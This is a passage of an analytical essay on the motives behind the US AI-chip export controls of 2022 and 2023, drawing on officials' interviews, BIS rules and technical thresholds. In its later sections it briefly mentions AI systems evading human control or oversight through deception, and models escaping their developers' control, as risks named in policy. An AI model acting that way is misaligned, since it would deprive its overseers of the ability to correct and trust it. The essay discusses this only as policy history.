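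Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls for part of the first Trump administration, argued for even broader controls on similar grounds. In an interview with GZERO (2024), she said that Chinese law would give the army access to any exported technology, so officials should ask of each item only whether they could tolerate the Chinese government having it. She wanted restrictions on all "enabling capabilities", including chips and chipmaking equipment, and thought Biden's rules had too many loopholes. She also said AI had been a focus of export control policy since Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. If officials like her had stayed in office, they might well have banned the chips. But she was speaking two years after the October 2022 rule, when the idea was no longer radical.

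The Taiwan crisis of August 2022 also gave officials who cared only about rivalry with China a reason to hurry. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August, China fired missiles into the waters around the island and sent almost two hundred aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls. BIS sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD the same month. But Biden had already approved the controls early that year, so the crisis can explain only part of how quickly they came.

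### The case that it would have stopped at tools and named firms

The first Trump administration is the closest available test of what rivalry with China alone would have produced. It was openly hostile to China's technology companies, and from May 2020 its foreign direct product rule could restrict chips made abroad with US technology. It used that power against Huawei, but still approved some sales of older technology to Huawei and SMIC for consumer products. Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List could still buy Nvidia's best chips. WIRED concluded that traditional concerns about military modernisation, human rights and fair markets were enough to explain everything the administration did. Those concerns did not lead it to ban chip sales to China as a whole.

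Trump's officials had only eight months between the Huawei rule and the end of their term, so they may have run out of time. The Biden team's actions are better evidence. It inherited the tools, the precedents and the hypersonics case, but its plan still began with chipmaking equipment. The people who wanted to add the chips then had to build support across the government. According to Estevez, the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did, but the two agreed on the direction. This suggests that there would still have been a rule without the White House team, but a narrower one.

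The chip ban's risks also made it an unlikely next step. Nvidia stood to lose some of its most profitable sales in a fast-growing market, and officials could not predict how Beijing would retaliate. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, but he wanted the export controls kept narrow. Officials had to believe the chips were exceptionally important to accept these risks, as Allen inferred at the time.

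Even the best explanation of the timing depends partly on such a belief. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Rasser and Wolf also thought the arrival of new chips was a key factor. But the H100's arrival made action urgent only for people who already wanted to keep it out of China.

The Netherlands, by comparison, was willing to stop exports to the Chinese military and to block exports of ASML's most advanced machines. In late 2022 it would not go further, because the link between commercial chipmaking tools and Chinese weapons seemed too indirect. A government that cared about military use but did not think AI would be decisive would probably stop at roughly that point. The comparison is imperfect because the Netherlands is not a rival of China in the way the United States is, and because ASML earned nearly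 15 percent of its revenue in China.

The choice of chips does not show whether earlier China policy would have produced the controls anyway, because similar hardware is used for both large AI models and weapons research. The American parts in the Chinese supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 already included coprocessors, which handle heavy calculations for a computer's main processor, much as AI chips do.

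Rivalry alone would probably have produced the factory controls and the stricter treatment of supercomputers by the end of 2022, and Cambricon would have joined the Entity List eventually. A chip ban for the whole of China probably would not have come by then. It would probably have followed within a year or two, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 soon convinced many officials with no earlier interest in AI that the chips mattered. If so, an unusually early belief in AI's importance brought the ban forward, though that belief need not have involved fear of catastrophe.

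## Who designed the 2022 controls, and what did they believe about AI?

The ban on AI chips came mainly from a small group in the White House who expected AI to become far more powerful as developers trained it with more compute. Several of them had published arguments for restricting China's chip supply before they took office. Their desire for the United States to have the most powerful AI first influenced what the government did. At least one of them had also thought for years about threats to humanity's survival, but the group's papers and later interviews do not show that this concern determined any part of the rule.

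### Where the designers came from

CSET opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker aligned with effective altruism. Effective altruists direct money and careers to wherever they think they will do the most good, and some of them prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan also worked at CSET.

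By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Chris McGuire, a civil servant who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had joined too. They took posts on the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and in the White House science office. Allen, the CSIS analyst, told The Wire China that CSET and the Commission had done more than any other institution outside the administration to think through such policies.

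Sullivan gave the group a base by creating a directorate for technology and national security within the National Security Council. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he said he had been lucky to have staff who would bang on his door about subjects like chip controls while he was dealing with a crisis. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra became a key architect of the policy and won the cooperation of the departments that had to agree to it. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra had known from his first day what he wanted, and that the team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

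Only a few steps connected an effective altruist funder to the White House, which is one reason some critics later accused the movement of capturing the policy. The funding helps explain why a Washington research centre was studying chip supply chains in 2019, and perhaps why these people were available in 2021. But grantees' arguments can differ from their funder's aims. The Commission, which was publicly funded and had a mandate from Congress, also recommended export controls on China.

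Matheny is the official most likely to have been motivated by concern about catastrophic risk. In his article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007, he argued that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worth a great deal, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. His worked example was an asteroid strike, not AI, but the article shows that he was interested in extinction risk fifteen years before the October 2022 rule. He left the White House in summer 2022 to head the research organisation RAND, after Biden had approved the controls but before BIS released them.

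Matheny had thought seriously about catastrophe and was close to the decision, but there is no sign that his concern changed the rule. His former colleagues' interviews contain only one story about him. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled Matheny asking how many other opportunities like the chip controls existed, and whether the team could do the same for ten other things. The team later did something similar for biology equipment. Someone worried about engineered pandemics might well ask Matheny's question, but so might anyone looking for ways to put pressure on China, and Buchanan told the story as an example of looking for high-leverage policies.

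### What they wrote before taking office

Four texts from 2020 and 2021 give a better idea of the group's reasoning, because their authors did not yet know how the policy or the technology would turn out.

Chhabra co-wrote *Agile Alliances*, which CSET published in February 2020. The report urged the United States to work with other democracies so that AI would develop in line with their values and not serve authoritarian governments. It proposed joint export controls as one defensive measure in a broader programme of shared research and common standards. This is mainly the strategic-lead motive, although democracies would share the lead. The report justified the controls by what an authoritarian government might deliberately do with AI.

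In April 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn published a much more specific paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, but they could not operate at the leading edge without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn argued that if the three countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep importing its best chips, and the democracies could then block sales for particular uses and to particular users. The paper combines the military-use and strategic-lead motives, because dependence would give the democracies an economic advantage and let them keep chips from the Chinese military and human rights abusers.

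The October 2022 rule departed from that plan by cutting off the chips as well as the machines. Keeping China as a customer is in some respects closer to compute governance than a ban is, because a supplier can attach conditions to a sale, which in principle could include safety precautions for Chinese developers. But Khan and Flynn had in mind conditions on who used the chips and for what, not on how safely developers trained their models.

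Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in August 2020, was a guide for policymakers with little technical background. He explained that machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, and he used these three inputs to sort policy options. For example, a government that considers algorithms most important should recruit talented researchers, while one that considers computing power most important should pay attention to chips and export controls. The same summer he argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, as he later summarised it for ChinaTalk, that Washington should shift its focus from data, where many people thought China had the advantage, to computing power.

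*The AI Triad* is about national security strategy and is mostly evidence of the strategic-lead motive. It is also the clearest early evidence that one of the designers saw compute as a way to influence AI progress. However, none of the arguments for restricting chips or tools in the three CSET papers depends on the claim that AI might escape its developers' control.

Catastrophic risk does appear in the Commission's final report of March 2021. The commissioners warned that AI-enabled weapons could cause a conflict to escalate unintentionally, and recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But they treated this as a problem of military policy and diplomacy, and made their chip recommendations in other chapters for other reasons. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations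 ahead of China in advanced chips, and to work with Japan and the Netherlands to deny China the most capable lithography machines. For AI chips, they proposed controls on particular end uses, to stop buyers from using American products to violate human rights.

Those recommendations are milder than the policy that followed. Two generations is roughly the margin that Sullivan rejected as too small in September 2022, and a control on particular end uses is much weaker than a presumption of denial for a whole country. The commissioners had to agree on a text, which may have moderated it. Even so, they had examined both the risks of AI and the supply of chips in the most prominent official study of AI and security, and they neither connected the two nor recommended a ban.

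The Commission's report discusses frightening scenarios openly but doesn't mention them in its discussion of chips. Individual authors who worried about catastrophe may have kept it out of papers meant for a Washington audience, but that doesn't explain the report's omission.

### The bet on scaling

The designers believed that the scaling laws, which are regularities in how AI models improve, would continue to hold. Few others in government took this idea seriously at the time. In early 2020, a team that included Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic reported that language models made steadily better predictions as developers increased compute, data and model size. The improvement followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced the model's error by about the same proportion. Nobody knew how long this pattern would last, but if it continued,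 developers could improve their AI by buying more chips.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI had interested him since about 2015, but he became convinced of its importance for international affairs only between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws became clear. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in May 2020, gave him further evidence that large investments in compute would pay off. He said this was enough for him and others who were about to join the administration. He acknowledged that in 2021 these were hypotheses he thought sound but could not prove.

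McGuire gave a similar account in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the administration had a theory in 2021 and 2022 that AI would improve exponentially and that compute would become much more important. Some officials were completely sure of this, while McGuire thought it was a strong possibility but by no means guaranteed.

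When the host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how McGuire and his colleagues ranked the risks from AI after ChatGPT came out, McGuire mostly described the danger of coming second. He went back to a year before ChatGPT's release and described what AI would do for whoever had the best of it. It would handle wartime logistics, improve commanders' decisions, pilot autonomous weapons and give its owner an advantage in cyber operations. He added that it would bring enormous economic benefits, along with a difficult economic transition. He expected models that could think as well as humans, at least in some fields, and concluded that the United States should be as far ahead as possible.

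The scaling theory also explains why the group could accept a policy with modest early results. McGuire compared the policy to "boiling the frog". A Chinese company could still train a fairly good model with the chips it had or could smuggle, which he said was why DeepSeek's success in 2025 had not surprised him. But as each generation of models needed more chips than the last, a shortage would hurt more, and being six months behind would be a bigger disadvantage. The theory concerns who is ahead, not whether the leading models are safe.

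### Did the policy need the belief?

McGuire and Buchanan both say the controls made sense even if their own views about AI were wrong. McGuire said everyone involved thought the policy would be worthwhile no matter what. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. He said that when the team justified the controls, they discussed nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips before considering very powerful AI, and that everything in that justification was true.

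Even if he is right, belief in transformative AI could still have mattered, as a simple calculation shows. A government should adopt the chip ban if M + pB is greater than C, where M is the ban's military benefit if AI does not improve much, B is the extra benefit of a lead in AI if scaling continues, p is the probability that it continues, and C is the harm from lost sales, annoyed allies and Chinese retaliation. McGuire and Buchanan are in effect saying that M alone was greater than C, so the ban was justified even if p was zero.

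Other officials do not seem to have thought the military case was sufficient. The first Trump administration had not restricted the chips, and the Biden team's plan started with chipmaking equipment. For anyone who thought M was smaller than C, or was unsure, a high estimate of pB would have been enough to justify the controls. The designers may have sincerely thought the military case was sufficient, but it had been available for years, and the people who finally acted on it were the ones who also believed in scaling.

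This calculation does not require a fear of catastrophe. B could include the value of preventing an AI disaster, if one thinks American developers are more careful or that a lead would give them time to be careful. The officials' accounts of what they hoped to gain do not include that value, with one possible exception.

That exception is Buchanan's March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Klein complained that people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years had almost no policies to propose. Buchanan replied that chip controls were an unusual example of a "robustly good" step that the government could take early "to buy the space I talked about before". He then mentioned the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced models, as another way to prepare the next administration to manage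 the technology. On this reading, the controls gave the country time to deal with a dangerous technology.

By late 2025 Buchanan was making the same point differently, telling ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power "buys us time", but that the country gets no credit if it wastes that time. His example was the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany worked out how to use in the Second. He was afraid that America would invent powerful AI and other countries would be first to apply it to national security. He may have wanted the time for safety, for getting AI into the armed forces, or for both, and it isn't clear from either interview which he had in mind in 2021.

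### What Sullivan believed

The designers needed Sullivan's support, and his views are easier to follow because he has talked about them so often. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that compute was central to gaining an advantage in it. He said he had spoken in 2022 of maintaining as large a lead as possible because a large lead in compute would help the United States keep its lead in AI, particularly for national security. AI was only one item on a long list in that speech, so his later explanation gives it more weight than the speech did.

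He gave a plainer account in summer 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said China was a serious competitor that could use high-end chips to gain a military or intelligence advantage, either through specific uses such as weapons systems or through general ones such as building very powerful AI. He called it common sense not to supply the chips, and said this was the "original impetus" for the controls. Large language models then led officials to reconsider which technologies to restrict.

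The first account starts with a belief about AI and explains the focus on chips as a result, while the second starts with chips as a military input and says language models became important later. The two are compatible, since a person can think of very powerful AI as the most important military input, and Sullivan probably did. The difference in emphasis may come from how the interviewers raised the subject. The Wire China had asked about Sullivan's phrase, while the podcast host, Nathan Labenz, had suggested that the purpose of the controls kept changing.

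Sullivan thought about AGI while in office. In 2022 he organised an exercise in the White House Situation Room where officials from several agencies worked through how an AI arms race with China might go. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The details and results are classified. The account does not give the month, so the exercise may have informed the October rule or come after it. Sullivan acknowledged that the participants had not considered that a later government might roll back the controls, which suggests that they took the controls more or less for granted.

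The exercise is good evidence that the national security adviser treated AGI as a serious possibility in the year of the first rule, but it does little to show that he feared losing control of it. It was about an arms race between two countries, and the same article describes him as seeing AI mainly as a way to gain an advantage over adversaries. The classified exercise could have included a scenario in which an AI system escaped human control, but nobody has said that it did.

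He told The Cognitive Revolution that he sorted the effects of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions. He found the last group "too imponderable at the moment" and concentrated on the other three. When Labenz pressed him, he said he took existential risks seriously but felt less able to offer answers. He also admitted to having trouble with abstractions such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He was speaking nearly three years after the October 2022 rule, when such ideas had become much more familiar. He is unlikely to have found them more compelling in 2022, before most of the evidence for them existed.

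His security concerns included terrorists and other groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which belong to the catastrophic-risk motive if the harm is large enough. But he linked the chip controls to the danger of a rival government gaining a military advantage. Refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies does little to stop terrorists from misusing models trained in the United States.

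A better-known statement came three days before he left office in January 2025, when he telephoned journalists at Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether China or America won the AI arms race. The warning isn't good evidence of what he believed in early 2022, because by the time he gave it he had received two more years of briefings from the heads of AI companies and had seen models far more capable than any that existed when Biden approved the controls.

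### Winning over the rest of the government

Buchanan would have gone further than the October 2022 rule. He told ChinaTalk that his view had always been "maximalist", but that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that he did not. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that one concern was possible retaliation by China, which officials had studied before they acted. He said they also wanted to separate technologies with real security implications from ordinary consumer goods, and had to win support from allies, American companies and a government whose members had very different views.

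Former officials told The Wire China that Biden had told his staff to use a scalpel. When Buchanan made a point in one meeting, someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and told him that "what we're doing here is practice". Buchanan thought the remark had some merit. He said the theory had been ready since 2019 or 2020, but that one should not lightly cut a country of China's size off from an important technology at the expense of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

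Chhabra had to secure the agreement of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. The military case was enough to persuade many of their officials, whether or not they shared his expectations of AI. The Energy Department, for example, maintains America's nuclear warheads, so its staff could judge for themselves whether advanced chips would help China simulate nuclear explosions, but they could not have checked a forecast about AGI in the same way.

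Commerce wanted a narrower rule than the White House did, and Estevez's public statements, which stressed military use, fit that approach. Asked in October 2022 about acting before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, he said the United States was making a "down payment" to show its allies that it had something at stake. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," he said. His remarks contain no theory of AI, and there is no reason to think he was hiding one.

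The White House group initiated the controls and drove much of their ambition, while the departments gave their consent, provided legal authority and set limits. A strong motive within the White House group could therefore have affected what the government did but left little trace in the text that BIS published, which had to give reasons everybody could accept. That would explain why AI takes up one paragraph of a rule whose main architects considered it the most important technology of the century. Buchanan's description of how they justified the controls fits this explanation well.

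By the same reasoning, a fear of catastrophe could have motivated the controls without appearing in the rule, so the lack of any mention of AI accidents there does not settle the matter. But Buchanan's belief in the importance of compute, which also had little place in the rule, appears in papers he published two years earlier, and McGuire and Sullivan have since described the same belief in detail. There is no comparable record of a fear of catastrophe, if one did motivate the controls.

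### How far to trust the recollections

In an August 2025 reconstruction, WIRED found that the people involved thought about AI in three ways. Some had in mind AGI or systems that could improve themselves. Others feared particular capabilities, such as cyberattacks or synthetic bioweapons. The rest were thinking mainly about missiles and other conventional military uses.

Those who had AGI in mind clearly believed in transformative AI, but WIRED's description doesn't make clear whether they feared losing control of it or losing the race to build it. The officials who have spoken on the record seem more worried about losing the race. Sullivan, for example, has said that he wants the United States to win the race to very powerful AI and regards denying chips as an advantage in that race.

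The fear of bioweapons and cyberattacks is harder to classify, because it could be a fear of the Chinese government or of anyone with a capable model. Export controls on a single country would be an odd remedy for the second fear. WIRED's summary does not distinguish between the two, and some officials may not have either.

All of these accounts have weaknesses. The interviews were held in 2025 and 2026, when AGI was a common topic in Washington, and Buchanan said he was proud that the group had acted before the rest of the world woke up. He also disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Some of WIRED's and The Wire China's sources spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check how close they were to the decision. The named witnesses are former colleagues who have had years to settle on a common story.

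In hindsight, people would tend to exaggerate how much belief in powerful AI shaped the controls. Politics, however, may have led former officials to play down any concern about catastrophic risk. By 2025, critics were attacking the controls as the work of effective altruists, so a former official who wanted them to survive had good reason to stress nuclear weapons and competition with China. Buchanan's insistence that the policy never depended on AGI is plausible, but it would also have helped defend the controls against those critics.

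These doubts apply less to the designers' belief in transformative AI than to any fear of catastrophe, because some evidence of the belief dates from before the controls. In 2020, Buchanan was already telling policymakers to concentrate on compute. The government then took an unusually costly step that fits this advice, and that officials with no strong views about AI had not taken. It is reasonable to conclude that the belief led the White House group to extend a plan for chipmaking tools to the chips themselves, and to press for the extended plan in 2021 and 2022. But not all the designers were certain that AI would be transformative, since at least one thought that scaling might fail.

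Fear of catastrophe may have privately motivated one or two of the same people, and Matheny's early writing makes that quite possible in his case. But the published accounts don't describe any decision that this fear would explain and the wish for a lead would not. Memos from 2021 or the records of the Situation Room exercise could still reveal one. A note from Matheny arguing for the chip ban because nobody, American or Chinese, could yet control very powerful AI would be enough evidence.

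## What drove the tightening of October 2023?

The October 2023 rule mostly closed a gap in the October 2022 rule. For a year Nvidia had legally sold China chips that trained AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and BIS rewrote the limits to stop those sales. ChatGPT, released between the two rules, gave officials more reason to stop the sales and a reason to write about large AI models directly. Ideas from people who feared an AI catastrophe probably influenced some of the rule's vocabulary, and perhaps a question that BIS put to the public, but none of the new restrictions depends on those ideas.

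### How the A800 stayed under the 2022 limits

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Multiplying by the length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

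According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the performance limit. The A100's links to other Nvidia chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for connection speed. The A100 is so close to both limits that the drafters very probably based them on it.

Nvidia had to change only one of those numbers. In November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800's processing score was still 4,992, but the chip no longer met both conditions, so it needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links slowed to the same speed. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, and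 Nvidia could sell it to any Chinese company that was not separately restricted.

### Why BIS had limited the links

When developers train a model on thousands of chips, they divide the model and its training data among the chips, which must keep exchanging results. If the links between chips are slow, the processors spend more time waiting. A chip that works alone, such as one that recognises targets inside a missile, has little use for fast links. BIS left chips unrestricted if their links were slow enough, however fast their processors were, so it must have been thinking mainly of chips that companies install in large groups.

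Weapons simulations also need fast links, so the link test alone doesn't show whether BIS was interested in AI or weapons research. The way BIS measured processing is better evidence. Physical simulations traditionally use 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors build up over many steps, while neural networks can use much less precise numbers. At 64 bits, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion operations per second, and 19.5 × 64 is 1,248, about a quarter of the 4,800 limit. The A100 exceeded the limit only because BIS also counted the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers use.

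The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a measure better suited to simulation, an older entry on the control list that rates computers by a formula counting 64-bit arithmetic. In the October 2023 rule, BIS answered an exporter's question about how the two entries fit together by explaining that the older formula adds up performance across many chips, while the new one applies to a single chip. The October 2022 rule also had a separate restriction on goods for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined by their 64-bit or 32-bit performance. So before ChatGPT existed, somebody involved in the drafting probably wanted to restrict hardware for training large AI models in particular. This fits Buchanan's and McGuire's accounts of their bet on scaling, but it also fits any other reason for caring about large models, including all three motives.

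The link test may also have been meant to protect the market for gaming cards, a large consumer market that officials did not want to disrupt. Gaming cards have fast processors but slow links, so the test spared them. If protecting that market was the main purpose, the link test is weaker evidence that officials were interested in AI training, though this purpose would not explain the decision to count low-precision arithmetic.

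### The 2023 arithmetic

In October 2023 BIS replaced the two joint conditions with two tests, either of which was enough to require a licence. It kept the processing score but renamed it total processing performance. Companies had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", so BIS worked with a technical advisory committee on a clearer one, which counts each multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The A800 performs 312 trillion of these combined steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 2 × 8, or 4,992, the same as before. The limit of 4,800 now applied regardless of the speed of a chip's links, so the A800 needed a licence.

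The alternative test uses performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The A800 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04, so it needs a licence under this test too. BIS explained that without a density limit, buyers could combine a larger number of smaller chips.

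Suppose Nvidia had cut the A800 into three identical chips. Each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04 and Nvidia would still need a licence. If it cut the A800 into four, each chip would score 1,248 and would not need a licence, but the buyer would have to connect many more of them.

BIS created a second tier for weaker data-centre chips. It covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters can ship these chips to China without a licence if they notify BIS first and it doesn't object within 25 days. For chips not meant for data centres, exporters can use the same procedure if the chip scores 4,800 or more, and chips that score less are exempt.

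The table applies both years' tests to five Nvidia chips, using published specifications. Speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed | 2022 test | Density | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | 6.04 | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | 6.04 | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free | about 19.4 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,285 | 64 | Free | about 8.7 | Notification |
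| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | about 2.9 | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. Its score is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2, so it falls outside both parts of the second tier. BIS had dropped its limit on link speed, the test most specific to large-scale training, in exchange for limits that were more expensive to avoid. This allowed Nvidia to give the H20 faster links than the A100 has.

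BIS was not quite consistent about whether it had kept the link-speed test. When a company asked for a clearer definition of link speed, BIS replied that it was retaining the test in the revised entry. But later in the same document, BIS described the revised entry as including only processing and density. CSET also reported, in an explainer on the new rule, that BIS had removed the link test. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft in which BIS had planned to keep it.

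### The causes on record

BIS wrote that public reporting, companies' comments and the intelligence agencies had alerted it to weaknesses in the October 2022 rule. It had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and the H800 fit that description better than any other chips on sale, though BIS did not name them in that passage.

BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The October 2022 chip controls applied to goods bound for China, so a Chinese company could buy A100s for a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The new rule requires a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the exporter knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise set up cloud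 services abroad and keep training AI models there.

To make smuggling harder, BIS extended the licence requirement to countries under a US arms embargo and to those it lists for national security or missile proliferation concerns, including several Gulf states, though it exempted some close partners. It said it would presume approval for most destinations not under an embargo, unless the buyer was based in China, Macau or an embargoed country. This presumption fits an effort to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. An official who feared powerful AI in anyone's hands would have had less reason to presume approval for buyers in the Gulf.

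The timing was partly procedural. BIS had issued the October 2022 rule as an interim measure and asked for comments, so it had to publish a response. It had also promised to review technical limits as chips improved. BIS received 43 relevant submissions and answered them under 78 headings. Much of the October 2023 rule consists of clarifications for exporters that are unrelated to AI models.

Some members of Congress also pressed for tighter controls. Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the administration in 2023 to ask for tighter limits on AI chips. Senator Marco Rubio also sent a letter urging stricter controls. These letters made it politically harder to leave the A800 on sale, but BIS already knew about the chip and had its own reasons to act. One member of Congress,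 however, forwarded a constituent's complaint that the October 2022 rule was overly broad, and asked BIS to keep it focused on national security.

The most direct evidence that ChatGPT mattered is a remark a senior official made when the rule came out. The official said that breakthroughs in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, had given regulators more insight into how companies develop and use large language models. By this account, regulators had watched an industry form around these models and could see better than in 2022 which chips it used and in what numbers. The official did not say that the models had turned out to be dangerous. The remark is also a single sentence from an official whose name and role are not public, so it can't show how much the new insight affected the rule.

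ChatGPT's effect on the market probably mattered as much as its effect on regulators. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, for delivery that year and the next. The A800 predated ChatGPT, but without the rush to build similar systems, its sales might have stayed low enough for BIS to take its time responding.

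Commerce Secretary Raimondo told reporters that the goal was still to limit China's access to chips that could lead to breakthroughs in AI with military uses. The changes to the limits support her claim, though officials have an interest in presenting a revision as continuity.

### What changed in the justification

In October 2022, BIS treated AI as one of several uses of advanced computing. A year later, it described a class of AI system as a danger in itself. It wrote that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" were particularly problematic because they could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. Developers train a foundation model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks.

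BIS listed military uses of frontier models that worried it, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks, though it did not define "capabilities of concern" in that passage. It also quoted the intelligence agencies' February 2023 assessment that China was rapidly improving its AI. BIS's argument now considered a model's size and abilities, whereas in 2022 it had written about what Chinese forces did with computing in general.

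The new argument about large AI models helped BIS answer an objection to the controls. One commenter had cited research showing that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls could do little to restrict. BIS conceded that this might be true of certain weapons but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did need advanced chips. It could now add that an AI model trained on the newest chips could help design a missile that contains only old ones. Officials therefore had a practical reason to adopt the language of foundation models, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

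BIS still feared that the models would work well for the Chinese military and help China towards its goal of surpassing the forces of the United States and its allies. In the passage justifying the expanded controls, it did not suggest that a model might malfunction, deceive its developers or escape their control, and it did not mention terrorists or amateurs. Its concern there about weapons of mass destruction was that a state might build them with the models' help.

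The Bureau of Industry and Security's companion rule on chipmaking equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), stays even closer to the old language, repeating the military uses listed in 2022 almost word for word. It says these continuing concerns had motivated the October 2022 rule and still required the controls. If officials had adopted a new theory of AI danger in 2023, one might expect them to have used it in both documents.

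The motive of keeping a strategic lead became slightly more visible in the legal text. One commenter quoted Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible and warned that unilateral controls would undermine it. BIS replied that the October 2022 controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, but justified them by citing the speed of technical advances that could serve sensitive national security activities and human rights violations. Another commenter predicted that China would come under growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI as chips made elsewhere outpaced the ones it could get. BIS acknowledged the comment but did not take up its argument about scaling and a widening lead, and instead discussed military-civil fusion and the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

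BIS came closest to endorsing a general concern about AI in its reply to one public comment. The comment said that if AI and supercomputers went unmonitored, they might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world at large, and BIS replied only, "BIS agrees." Read literally, this is a statement about global danger from misuse, which the October 2022 rule had not contained. But the same commenter had praised the rule for addressing the military use of these computers, and BIS had grouped the comment with others that supported its national security case. BIS was responding to 78 topics and had little reason to dispute a supportive comment, and it didn't connect the reply to any change in the rule.

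### The executive order of 30 October

Thirteen days after BIS released the rule, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used similar terms. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

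The White House was willing to name loss of control in a legal document in October 2023, so the BIS rule's omission of it is more informative than it would have been a year earlier. Officials could no longer expect readers to find the idea bizarre. They already had a term whose definition would soon include loss of control, and BIS used a close variant of that term to write about China's weapons.

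The order also applied to American companies. It required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training, security and safety test results. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations of total training compute, regardless of the developer's nationality. With this requirement the government acted on a worry about capable models themselves, using a legal power over domestic industry that BIS's export rules do not provide.

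The two texts probably share some drafters or reviewers, though neither the White House nor BIS has published drafts that would prove it. The administration had announced in July 2023 that it was working on the order, so officials were writing both documents at the same time. Buchanan, one of the designers of the chip controls, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI and helped coordinate the order. BIS recorded its rule as a significant regulatory action, which the White House budget office reviews before publication. Someone very probably compared the terminology in the two texts.

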